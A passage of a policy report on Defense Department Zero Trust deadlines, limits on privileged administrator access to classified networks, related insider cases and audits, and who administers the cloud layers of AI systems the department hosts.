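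The timing also suggests the department is behind. In February 2025 Kipe named identity tools and automated data tagging as the two main gaps, and expected to have both by the end of September that year. More than 13 months after that date, DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype. Proposals were due by 30 November, which left ten months to choose a company, build and test the system, and move users to it without unscheduled downtime.

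Some components may still reach target level in time, because DISA is replacing a system that already works to some extent, and a component can control its administrators with its own identity and PAM tools. DISA also has a reason to emphasize the old system's faults, since it wants a new one. But unless the new system arrives unusually quickly, many components will probably reach the deadline with a mixture of old and new tools. They may then rely heavily on the words "where possible" in the department's requirements for temporary rights.

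### Strategy 2.0

In September 2025 Resnick promised a second version of the Zero Trust strategy by January 2026, but by December he expected it around March (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025)). As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published it.

Even if it appears soon, it may change little for administrators of ordinary computer networks. Resnick described it mainly as an extension to operational technology, internet-connected devices, critical infrastructure and weapon systems, and he announced no new rules on privileged accounts. It would matter more to someone like a technician who administers the control system for a base's power supply. The department had already published 84 target-level and 21 advanced-level outcomes for operational technology in November 2025. The provisional deadlines are the ends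 of fiscal 2030 and 2033.

The 2022 strategy and the current list of activities still apply to IT administrators. In July 2025, the department also issued a temporary memorandum on implementing the strategy. As of May 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, gave the memorandum's expiry date as 17 July 2026. The department often extends these memoranda, so it may well have renewed this one.

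### Who sets the rules for top secret networks?

*Zero Trust Sprint Update*, a December 2025 presentation (Resnick, 2025), applies both IT deadlines, fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2032, to "Unclass & Secret Systems". That category does not include JWICS, which is a top secret network.

The position is harder to understand because DoD states, in a note in its list of activities, that the National Manager for national security systems sets Zero Trust guidance for those systems, "rather than the DoD". Those systems include all classified networks. The director of the NSA has been the National Manager since a 1990 presidential directive. The White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022) gave the director more authority.

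The most sensible reading of the note is that the NSA can set the guidance for securing these systems, while the department decides when its components must reach each level. Taken literally, the note would also remove SIPRNet from the department's control, but Resnick includes secret systems in the programme, and the note itself describes the strategy as department-wide.

So far the NSA has published advice without a deadline. It developed its optional 2026 guidelines partly in its role as National Manager, according to its *ZIG Discovery Phase*. A binding rule might come from the Committee on National Security Systems, which had drafted a Zero Trust policy (number 21) by the time of the Inspector General's audit. No final version appears to be public. A job notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists a 2022 National Manager memorandum that Zero Trust plans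 should follow, but does not include any date from it.

The director of the department's Zero Trust office told the auditors that ODNI is mainly responsible for JWICS, and Sherman had divided the work in much the same way for his 2023 data call. Congress had asked for a strategy that covered classified networks, so the gap seems to come from how the government divides responsibility for SCI rather than from the law.

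| Network | Who is responsible for Zero Trust | Public deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Main unclassified network | The department's CIO | Target level by 30 September 2027; advanced level by fiscal 2032 |
| SIPRNet (up to secret) | The department's CIO, with NSA guidance | Same |
| JWICS (top secret and SCI) | ODNI | No firm date; a 2024 roadmap aimed for an "intermediate" level by 30 September 2027 |
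| Special access networks, for programmes with extra limits on access | ODNI | No specific date |

### What is known about JWICS

The intelligence agencies adopted their own Zero Trust strategy for 2023 to 2028. They aimed to reach a "basic" level by 30 September 2025 and an "intermediate" one by 30 September 2027, according to Federal News Network's *Intelligence community pushes for 'AI at scale' under new IT roadmap*. The second date matches the Defense Department's deadline for its "target" level, but the two levels may have different requirements, and an "intermediate" network might still let administrators keep permanent rights.

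It is also unclear how binding the dates are. ODNI's *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024), the roadmap that contains them, calls them commitments but also states that it "does not mandate IC element action", meaning that it does not order any intelligence agency to act.

Then, in March 2026, ODNI announced that it had "defined and rolled out" a new Zero Trust strategy centred on protecting data wherever it is. The announcement, *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), gives no deadline and does not mention whether the agencies reached the basic level in 2025. It is unclear whether the new strategy keeps the 2027 date. No public document appears to set a firm date by which administrators on JWICS must give up permanent rights.

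JWICS isn't necessarily behind. ODNI may have set strict deadlines in documents it keeps secret, and some intelligence agencies may be ahead of the rest of the Defense Department. In August 2026, for example, the chief information officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency described a strategy of identity-based access controls and a network divided into small segments (GovCIO Media's *5 Takeaways from DoDIIS 2026* (2026)). The Air Force added Zero Trust to its SCI manual in March 2026, which suggests that ODNI's direction is reaching the services.

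The DIA, which runs JWICS, was already planning in 2021 to add Zero Trust technology to the network (Breaking Defense, 2021). But the DIA cannot enforce need to know on its own, because JWICS joins many local networks and has more than a million users. Doug Cossa, then the agency's CIO, said after the leak that under Zero Trust the local networks would determine each user's "entitlements", or which data that person may open. Labels on the data would then allow systems to enforce those entitlements.

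Enforcing need to know this way depends on standards for tagging data, and Cossa expected that work to take a while, according to Federal News Network's *DIA's cyber assessments, including insider threat defenses, key to modernizing top-secret network*. He gave no date. The DIA's inspectors examine how local networks manage user accounts, so they could notice a base where technicians have more rights than they need. Once the tags exist, the inspectors could also check whether agencies use them properly.

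To keep a technician like Teixeira away from intelligence, his base would have to give him the right entitlements, and agencies would have to label the reports they publish. If an agency had not labeled its reports and its website checked only his clearance, he could still read them.

Many bases have both SIPRNet and JWICS computers, and the same administrator may look after both. By October 2027, she might have to request administrator rights for two hours to patch a SIPRNet server, but still have permanent rights on JWICS, which holds more sensitive information.

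## What have later audits and incidents shown?

Audits, realistic tests and security failures can show whether limits on administrators work, but there is little public evidence from them. In 2025 the FBI arrested another IT specialist who had access to a wide range of intelligence. In 2026 hackers reportedly reached the controls of an Air Force cloud platform. No public audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether administrators have more rights than they need.

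### An IT specialist in the insider-threat division

Nathan Laatsch joined the DIA as a civilian in 2019, worked with its Insider Threat Division and had a top secret clearance, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025). In an email to a friendly foreign government, he described his job as a technical role supporting the agency's security office and offered to share finished intelligence reports, some unprocessed intelligence and other classified documents.

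The FBI learned of the offer from a tip in March 2025. Laatsch had sent photographs of two government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but other details on one of them were enough to identify him, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (2026). An undercover agent then wrote to him, posing as a representative of the foreign government. Laatsch left a thumb drive in a Virginia park around 1 May. It contained secret and top secret material that he had copied by hand. Agents arrested him on 29 May when he delivered more.

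Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defense information. He admitted giving it to someone he thought represented a foreign state (JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*). He faces up to life in prison, and a federal judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

The Laatsch case is not clear evidence that the DIA's monitoring failed, because the copying that prosecutors described began in April, after the FBI had opened its investigation. Investigators then had a reason to let Laatsch continue, since they wanted to catch him handing over documents. If monitoring software did produce an alert that spring, prosecutors had no need to mention it. But the first known warning was an email that Laatsch chose to send, and a more careful person would have given investigators less information.

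The case is more informative about access. Laatsch told the undercover agent that his position let him reach several classified repositories, and he wrote that he had chosen "a decent sample size" to show the range of reports he could open. This was two years after Teixeira's arrest. Laatsch's agency runs JWICS and inspects how well other organizations on it monitor their users, so one would expect its own controls to be among the stronger ones.

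As with Teixeira, the published reports do not show whether he used an ordinary account or administrator rights. He may also have had a better reason to see intelligence than a technician who repairs workstations. For example, someone who examines an insider-threat alert may need to read the documents that the suspect opened. That would justify access to those documents, but probably not the freedom to assemble a sample for a foreign government. Without knowing his exact duties, it is hard to tell whether the DIA gave him more access than his job required.

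Barring insider-threat staff from intelligence would therefore be harder than barring IT staff, which would probably have stopped Teixeira. An agency could instead give insider-threat staff access to files one case at a time, much as just-in-time administration grants access to a server for a single repair.

A single prosecution cannot show how common such access is. Publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because the public mostly hears about insiders who face charges. If monitoring catches someone early, the agency may revoke their access without announcing it.

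### The breach of Cloud One

The Air Force started Cloud One, its shared cloud platform, in 2017. It combines computing services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, and runs scores of applications, including some for pay, maintenance and logistics. One application tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations, and another combines radar data from across North America.

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that hackers had broken into the US Air Force's Cloud One computing platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 27 November 2026). Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole any data. The Air Force said it does not comment on the security of specific systems.

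Two of the people said the intrusion was discovered within the previous month or so, during work to upgrade the platform. This suggests that routine monitoring had missed it, at least for a while, though the story leaves out what the staff noticed and when the hackers first got in.

One source said the hackers exploited a software flaw to reach the cloud's control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote. Administrators use this software to create servers, change settings and decide who can use what. An intruder who controls it may have much of an administrator's power without stealing an administrator's password. The source said the hackers could, in theory, have checked the status of military aircraft or the movement of spare parts, but it was unclear whether they did.

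If this account is right, a PAM tool might not have prevented the breach. Keeping administrators' passwords in a vault does little to protect against a flaw in the software that enforces permissions, because the hacker may not need to log on as an administrator. Fast patching and restricting which machines can connect to the control plane would be better defences. Both fit within Zero Trust, but neither depends on limiting what administrators may do.

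The only direct report about privileged accounts came from another source, who said some users had lost their administrator rights after the discovery. The most likely explanation is probably that the Air Force revoked the rights as a precaution, since it also blocked updates to applications already running on the platform. But the hackers may have taken over those accounts, or the Air Force may have discovered that the users never needed the rights, which would mean it had not finished cutting back permissions.

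Because of that block, Air Force personnel could not apply fixes while the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. The service also paused its work on moving back-office applications to Cloud One.

Temporary administrator rights might have made the response less disruptive. If few people have permanent rights, responders can stop approving new requests and then allow urgent patches one by one. Responders facing 200 permanent administrators have to decide quickly whose rights to remove, and may stop useful work along with the intruder's. It is unclear which arrangement Cloud One used.

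In a 2023 commentary, Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" in stopping attempts to penetrate the platform. That figure is not very reassuring, because it can include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

Bernstein cited experts who concluded from the breach that Zero Trust must keep changing and is never finished. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the breach does not show that the department's Zero Trust controls failed. Components have until September 2027 to reach target level, and the Air Force has not disclosed which controls were working on Cloud One. The Reuters story also contains no evidence that an insider was involved, so the breach is weak evidence about the reforms that followed the Discord leak.

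### What auditors have checked

Auditors had found problems with access to classified networks well before the leak. In March 2019 the department's Inspector General reported that the Army, Navy and Air Force had not ensured that approving officials kept complete, approved access forms for SIPRNet users, or that users had taken the required annual security training (Nextgov's *Problems with Pentagon’s Classified Data Access Could Put Lives at Risk*). Officials had no process for checking the forms or the training. The Inspector General had raised such issues in earlier reports, but the services had not satisfied the recommendations.

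Missing forms make it hard to limit an administrator's rights. If a technician can change permissions on every server at a base, a reviewer needs to know what access somebody approved, and why, to decide whether that is excessive. Without a form, the reviewer can only ask the technician or his supervisor, and both have a reason to defend the current arrangement.

The public summary of the 2019 audit omitted two other findings, so it is unclear whether either concerned privileged accounts. The Army promised new guidance within a year. Since then, Sherman has ordered components to certify their access controls, and the department has announced an automated replacement for the paper form. Automation should help with incomplete forms, since software can reject a request that lacks an approval, but it cannot ensure that the approver considered the request carefully. The Inspector General does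 not appear to have repeated the audit publicly, so the old findings are not good evidence about SIPRNet today.

In December 2024 the Defense Department's Inspector General published an audit of mobile devices, such as phones and tablets, that staff can use for classified work (DODIG-2025-053). The Inspector General recommended that the Defense Information Systems Agency fix its inventory records for all of these devices.

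The auditors also wanted every component to review its own programme, correct any problems and report to the department's CIO. They listed eight minimum steps, but the public version redacts four of them. The other four cover accurate inventories, complete training, complete user agreements and a yearly review of incident response plans. A public database of inspectors' recommendations lists the advice to DoD OIG's components and to DISA as open, meaning the auditors have not yet accepted that the work is finished, though some of it may be.

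None of the four public steps requires a component to recheck whether each person still needs a device, though a redacted step might. The audit is relevant to administrators mainly by analogy, because unrecorded phones and forgotten accounts are equally hard to take back.

A broader DoD OIG review, *The DoD’s FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (April 2025), reported on 12 of the measures that inspectors general use to judge federal agencies' information security. The department generally had policies for all 12, but officials did not consistently follow them. For example, they did not always collect statements from software suppliers certifying the use of secure development practices.

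The Inspector General made 12 recommendations, partly to make sure that components put the necessary security controls in place. The department agreed to all of them, but they were still open when the advisory came out. The public version redacts much of the detail, including the department's overall rating for each year from 2021 to 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department has reached level four on the five-level scale, the minimum that counts as effective.

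This review is better evidence than the 2025 audit of Zero Trust plans because it covered whether people followed the policies as well as whether the policies existed. But the public findings do not show whether any of the problems involved administrators' accounts.

A direct audit of administrators would be fairly simple. Auditors could choose 60 privileged accounts at random from a component's list, compare each account's rights with its owner's current duties, and check whether any temporary rights had expired on time. If none of the 60 had excess rights, the auditors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the listed accounts did. They would also have to search the systems for accounts missing from the list.

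### What the Pentagon's testers found

The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of weapons and other major systems. These include attacks on their computers by friendly teams, which can reveal weaknesses that a review of documents would miss. In fiscal 2025 the office judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face, and rated six as survivable, two as partially survivable and four as not survivable, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities.

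Half is higher than the rate for the previous nine years, when the office rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable, but it is not strong evidence of improvement. If the underlying rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would be survivable about one time in eight. The office also assesses different systems each year, and one year's systems may be easier to defend than another's.

DOT&E also reported that cyber testing was limited because some networks and subsystems were off-limits. The Navy deferred one cyber test of a version of its littoral combat ship, a small warship, because the equipment was unavailable. A Navy team later tested the security of one such ship, but the test was too narrow for DOT&E to judge whether the ship could withstand a cyberattack.

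These totals contain little information about administrators. They do not separate attacks that used a stolen administrator password from attacks that exploited a software flaw, and they do not measure how quickly anyone would notice a dishonest employee. A system could also resist outside hackers while giving its own technicians far more access than they need.

The insider-threat tests that Congress required in section 1537 should be more useful. The first round was due to finish by December 2025, but no component appears to have published its results. The department could at least disclose how many components detected the testers and how many days each took.

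## Who administers AI systems hosted for the Defense Department?

A hosted AI system, meaning a model that runs on servers operated by or for the Defense Department, has administrators from several employers. The system typically sits on a cloud company's machines. The model's developer or the cloud company runs the software that produces the answers, and a government office or a contractor runs the website that staff see. The department has named its AI suppliers but has published very little about whose employees can log on to which part, so outsiders have to infer much of this from how such systems normally work.

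### Where the models run

The largest service is GenAI.mil, a website where staff use commercial AI models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, 1.7 million people had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

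The department assigns each cloud service an "impact level" based on how sensitive its data are. The models on GenAI.mil are approved for level 5, the highest for unclassified data. That includes controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not secret.

The military's ChatGPT Mil is separate from the commercial product. A former defense official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that preparing such a model means finding computing power, compiling data for the model to use, and tracking users and their security conditions. DISA builds the environment, the former official said, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. DISA staff therefore probably have administrator rights over at least part of that environment.

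A separate cloud provider may own the servers. OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) to run the model in "authorized government cloud infrastructure" and keep the department's data isolated there, but did not name the provider. Isolation keeps the data out of OpenAI's public service, but an OpenAI engineer might still be able to log on to the isolated copy of the model.

On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements for classified work with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, which developed Grok. The agreements cover impact level 6, for data classified up to secret, and level 7, which Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes only as supporting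 "highly restricted data".

The Department of War's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, commits all eight companies to providing resources at both levels but does not specify what each will do. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared the department's main cloud contract, which covers every classification level, since December 2022, so they probably supply most of the servers, while OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection probably supply models. Google can supply both, and NVIDIA makes chips as well as models.

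Some of this was already running by September. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' after a dispute over contract terms, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work already moved included everything on the Maven Smart System, military software from Palantir, whose users now had ChatGPT and Grok.

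But less than two weeks later Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, Harper reported. Most likely, particular classified systems such as Maven already had commercial models, but a general service like GenAI.mil had not yet reached those networks.

Some models also run on servers that the government owns. Mazol recalled the "homebrew, bespoke models" that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built before GenAI.mil. Companies also sell products for this, including Google, which offers a version of Gemini that runs on hardware in the customer's own data centre with no connection to Google or the internet. A base could in principle run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with no outside help. Both NVIDIA and Reflection have worked on open-weight models.

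Commercial clouds for secret and top secret work are also cut off from the internet. Government-owned servers differ in who employs the administrators. On these servers, a sergeant or a local contractor may do jobs that an Amazon or Microsoft employee would do in a commercial cloud, and one person may do several of those jobs.

### What there is to read

A hosted AI system contains model weights and user conversations, both of which are worth stealing. The weights are the stored numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. The conversations include users' prompts, any documents they attach, and the answers they receive.

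An officer who wants a summary of ten secret reports may paste the full text of all ten into an AI system's prompt. If the service saves conversations, its storage fills with extracts from classified reports and evidence of what the military is worried about. An administrator who can open that storage may not need to search SIPRNet or JWICS for reports, because users have already collected them there.

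Disk encryption does not protect a model's weights or prompts from an administrator who controls the server while it runs. An ordinary chip must have both in readable form to compute an answer, so that administrator could in principle copy either.

A newer technique called confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor keeps its working memory encrypted and proves which software it has loaded before it receives the keys, so an administrator of the machine sees only encrypted data. In April 2025, Google and NVIDIA announced that they would use it to protect Gemini and customers' data on disconnected hardware. The department has not said publicly whether its deployments use it.

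Model weights take up much more storage than prompts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying that over a 10-gigabit link takes at least 13 minutes and ought to stand out in the network's records, though the copy would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Ten thousand prompts of two pages each come to roughly 50 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video.

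### One deployment, layer by layer

In a hypothetical system, the department runs a developer's private model in a commercial cloud approved for secret data, and staff use it through a chat site on SIPRNet. The table lists who probably administers each layer. The clearances follow from the department's rules for secret clouds. The employers and the last two columns are inferences from ordinary practice, because no public document lists the staff of such a system.

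| Layer | Likely employer | Clearance | Could they read the weights? | Could they read prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Cloud provider | Secret | Only from unencrypted disks | Only from unencrypted disks |
| Host operating system and virtual machines | Cloud provider | Secret | Yes, unless the hardware prevents it | Yes, unless the hardware prevents it |
| Cloud platform | Cloud provider; government or integrator for the department's own accounts | Secret | Yes, with control of the right storage and keys | Yes, with control of the right storage and keys |
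| Model-serving software | AI developer or cloud provider | Secret | Yes | Yes |
| User application | Government or integrator | Secret | Normally no | Yes, if it stores them |

A technician in the building replaces failed disks and chips but cannot read an encrypted disk without the keys. On a company's own premises, the industrial security rule (32 CFR part 117) applies too.

Administrators at the next layer, the cloud server, have more access. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are separate simulated computers that share its hardware. The host software that divides up the hardware can ordinarily inspect each machine's memory. An administrator with full control of the host could therefore read a prompt while the model was answering it, even without an account on the chat site.

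Some providers have designed their servers to avoid this danger. Amazon says its Nitro servers have no mechanism for its own staff to log on to the host or read customers' memory. Staff maintain the machines through a limited set of commands. If the department's models run on servers like these, the "yes" in the second row becomes close to "no". The people who write and approve the host software would still need to be trusted, because a malicious update could restore the access.

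The cloud platform is the set of services that customers use to create machines, store files and manage encryption keys. Its administrators are the provider's employees, who maintain the services, and the department's staff or contractors, who control the department's accounts and decide which users and programs may access each data store. A contractor with broad rights over those accounts might be able to copy the saved conversations without accessing the host. Whether she could also copy the model's weights depends on where they are stored. A developer that wants to protect its model would keep them in a separate account that the customer cannot open.

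Model-serving software loads the weights onto the chips, passes prompts to the model and returns the answers. Its administrators have the most direct access to the weights and to the prompts and answers. Who they are depends on the commercial arrangement, of which there are at least two kinds.

In the first, the cloud company runs other companies' models for its customers. Amazon's service of this kind, Bedrock, keeps the developers' model weights on Amazon's systems. Its public documentation states that developers have no access to the accounts where their models run or to customers' prompts.

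In the second arrangement, the developer stays involved. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a classified deployment. The company wrote that it would deploy only through the cloud, run its own "safety stack", and run and update classifiers, which are programs that check how people are using the model. It wanted to verify for itself that nobody used the model for purposes it had ruled out, such as mass domestic surveillance. Cleared OpenAI engineers would work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

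A classifier of this sort normally has to process prompts, answers or both. If it flags a conversation, somebody has to decide whether the flag was justified, most easily by reading the conversation. OpenAI did not say who would review flagged conversations or whether its staff would see the full text. But the safeguard probably gives some OpenAI staff or government reviewers a reason to read classified conversations they had no part in.

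OpenAI said the cloud-only condition was meant to keep its models off "edge devices", such as equipment in the field, where they might power autonomous weapons. The condition also means that fewer administrators on bases and ships can access a copy of the model's weights.

Contract papers support part of OpenAI's account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system, including at combatant commands. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might explain who can inspect prompts or change the safeguards.

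The papers The Intercept had for Google and xAI contain no such section. They came from the earlier prototype contracts, which the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO 2025). The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's and xAI's classified deployments, so the missing section doesn't show that nobody oversees their models.

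An embedded engineer may or may not be an administrator, depending on the job. Teaching a planning staff to write better prompts requires only an ordinary account, while connecting the model to a database of supply records may require rights over the application, the database or both. The published contract language would cover either job.

The top layer is the application, the site or program that people use. CDAO and its contractors are probably responsible for GenAI.mil's application, and Palantir is largely responsible for Maven's. The application sends prompts to the model and displays the answers, so its administrators rarely need access to the model's weights. But they may well be able to open saved conversations, and they can usually decide which users can see which projects and files.

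Administrators may also control what the model can look up. If an administrator connects it to an archive through a single account with broad access, the model could retrieve a report for a user who could not open it directly. A safer design checks the user's permissions at every search.

A top secret network would have the same layers, but their administrators would presumably need top secret clearances and, on JWICS, SCI access. Stealing an open-weight model's weights would usually be pointless, since anyone can download them, unless someone had trained the model further on classified material. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so the altered weights would need the same protection as the classified material.

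### Who may work on the cloud

The department's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* sets the rules for a cloud provider's staff, and the rules become stricter as the data become more sensitive. The table summarizes the 2022 edition, which the department has since reorganized and amended.

| Impact level | Data | Rule for the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or less sensitive unclassified data | A basic background check |
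| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | US persons with a background investigation and a nondisclosure agreement |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | Same as level 4 |
| 6 | Data up to secret | US citizens with a secret clearance and a nondisclosure agreement |

US persons include permanent residents as well as citizens. At levels 4 and 5, the depth of the investigation depends on the job. People with the most powerful access need the kind of investigation that normally precedes a top secret clearance, but they do not need the clearance itself, so an engineer who maintains the servers behind GenAI.mil may not have a clearance.

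The guide does not cover level 7. Rules for top secret clouds come largely from the intelligence agencies, and much of the detail is not public.

These requirements concern who a person is more than how much that person may do once inside. A background check also cannot establish whether someone understands the commands they type, and Microsoft's support arrangements showed how much that understanding matters.

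### The digital escorts

On 15 July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The engineers could not lawfully have accounts on those systems, so Microsoft paired them with "digital escorts", people in the United States who had security clearances and access to the systems.

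An engineer described a task, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sent the commands to the escort, who entered them into the government's system. Microsoft said that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts were trained to protect them.

The arrangement kept foreign engineers out only in a narrow sense. Many escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience, and some earned barely more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the team trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious but "really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said an escort would not know if a script labelled as a server repair did something else.

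The escort programme divided an administrator's job between two people. The escort had the account, the clearance and the legal right to access the system, while the engineer had the technical knowledge and chose the commands. An ordinary log would record those commands under the escort's name.

The systems that the escorted engineers maintained were unclassified. ProPublica placed the work at impact levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations. It did not report that the engineers had worked on secret or top secret clouds, and it did not identify any stolen data. Its reporting covered general cloud maintenance and gave no evidence that the engineers had accessed an AI model. However, GenAI.mil now runs at level 5, and an AI model, like any other program, depends on the cloud infrastructure beneath it.

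John Sherman had not heard of the programme while he was the department's chief information officer. "I probably should have known about this," he told ProPublica. Microsoft said it had disclosed its practices to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department in early 2025. It mentioned escorted access for people who had not passed the required screening, but not that any of them were foreign or in China.

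Within days, on 18 July, Microsoft announced that engineering teams in China would no longer provide technical help for the department's cloud services. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a quick review of the department's other cloud contracts for similar arrangements. In August he said that the use of Chinese nationals on the department's cloud systems had ended, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, and demanded an outside audit of the programme at the company's expense. He also ordered a separate investigation into whether the engineers had left anything harmful in the code. The department does not appear to have published the results of the audit or the investigation.

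That September the department barred cloud suppliers from using staff in China and other adversary countries on its systems, and required a record of any maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. The wording did not rule out continued help from engineers from other countries. In December Congress put the ban on access from adversary countries into the defense policy law for fiscal 2026.

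The ban addresses the engineers' location, the most alarming part of the story. It does less about administrators who enter commands they don't understand, which can happen just as easily when the expert guiding them by phone is in Seattle. Hosted AI makes such calls likely, because the developer's engineers know how to repair model-serving software and few people who maintain government networks do. If a secret system breaks down and the developer's engineer lacks the clearance to work on it, someone with clearance may end up typing the commands for them.

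## Which of the measures reach the administrators of hosted AI systems?

Most of the measures cover government staff, and contractors who work on government servers, whether or not those servers run an AI model. Far fewer can be shown to cover the employees of cloud companies and AI developers, who probably have the most direct access to a commercial model's weights.

This is mainly because Austin, Sherman and Congress addressed their orders to components, and the Department of Defense counts only government bodies as components. A company has to do what its contract requires, and most of the relevant contracts are secret or heavily redacted.

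Three of the measures concern AI specifically. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is optional. The other two are provisions of the defense policy law for fiscal 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) orders a security policy for AI, and its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework that AI contractors will have to follow.

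The table applies to a system that handles data up to secret. "By its terms" means the measure's text covers the administrators or the systems they work on. "Through a contract" means the measure reaches them only if the department imposes it on their employer by contract. "Not shown" means no public document connects the measure with them, although an unpublished contract might.

| Measure | Government staff | Contractors on government servers | Cloud provider staff | AI developer staff |
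|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance before access to classified information | By its terms | By its terms | By its terms | By its terms |
| Need-to-know limits on repositories (Sherman, 2023) | By its terms | By its terms | Not shown | Not shown |
| Removal of unneeded privileged accounts (Sherman, 2023) | By its terms | By its terms | Not shown | Not shown |
| UAM on classified systems (section 1537 and Instruction 5205.16) | By its terms | By its terms | Through a contract | Through a contract |
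| Ban on everyday use of privileged accounts (section 1537) | By its terms | By its terms | Not shown | Not shown |
| Realistic insider-threat tests (section 1537) | By its terms | By its terms | Not shown | Not shown |
| Zero Trust controls on privileged accounts, due by September 2027 | By its terms | By its terms | Not shown | Not shown |
| AI security guide of 2025 (optional) | By its terms | By its terms | By its terms | By its terms |
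| AI security policy (section 1512) | By its terms, once issued | By its terms, once issued | Not shown | Not shown |
| AI security framework (section 1513) | By its terms, once issued | Through a contract, once issued | Through a contract, once issued | Through a contract, once issued |

### The hard cells

On government servers, the measures mostly apply to contractors in the same way as to government staff, because the rules cover the component's system. If a component must put every privileged account on a server into its privileged access management (PAM) tool, that includes contractors' accounts.

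Section 1513 is the exception because Congress applied its contract requirements to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A firm that maintains a base's servers under a general IT contract might not be covered, even if one of the servers runs a model.

User activity monitoring (UAM) is the hardest measure to assess. Component heads must make sure that it covers classified systems authorized under the industrial security program. But DISA has its own process for authorizing commercial clouds, so that requirement may not cover every secret cloud. The cloud company's engineers don't answer to a component head, so any duty to monitor them has to come through an agreement with their employer.

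The monitoring rules directly cover a developer's engineer who works at a combatant command on one of its workstations, much as they cover any other contractor there. If she works from her company's own cleared office, whether the rules apply to her depends on the contract. In either case, the monitoring agent on her workstation may not capture everything that happens on the server she is repairing.

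Zero Trust requires a component to control the administrator accounts it holds in a commercial cloud. It does not reach the accounts that the provider's staff use to maintain the underlying machines, because the component does not manage those accounts. Some providers may restrict them more tightly than the department would, but the provider decides whether to do so.

GenAI.mil is unclassified, so the clearance rule doesn't apply there, and section 1537's requirements on user activity monitoring and least privilege concern classified networks. The ban on everyday use of privileged accounts still applies to the component's own administrators.

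### Rules written for AI

The department first published its AI security guide in July 2024 and revised it on 14 July 2025. The guide has the widest reach of the measures in the table because it covers both AI systems that the department runs and those that contractors or others run on its behalf. It is also the least binding, because system owners choose which of its recommendations are "appropriate and feasible" and it doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though components should use it for upgrades and annual reviews.

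For deployed systems, the guide lists least privilege, separation of duties and plans for handling insider incidents as priorities, both for the model and for the servers it runs on. For the model, it adds a log of privileged actions and monitoring for unusual account use. These are sensible controls for administrators, though some will be in place even without the guide because every department system needs a security authorization.

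However, the Department of Defense left Zero Trust out of the guide, on the grounds that it protects data "whether AI is involved or not". That is true, but the omission leaves components without advice on which accounts around a model should go into the vault first. Officials may also decide to run an AI system without security monitoring if they document and justify the risk. For systems that handle SCI, the guide only refers readers to existing department and intelligence community policies.

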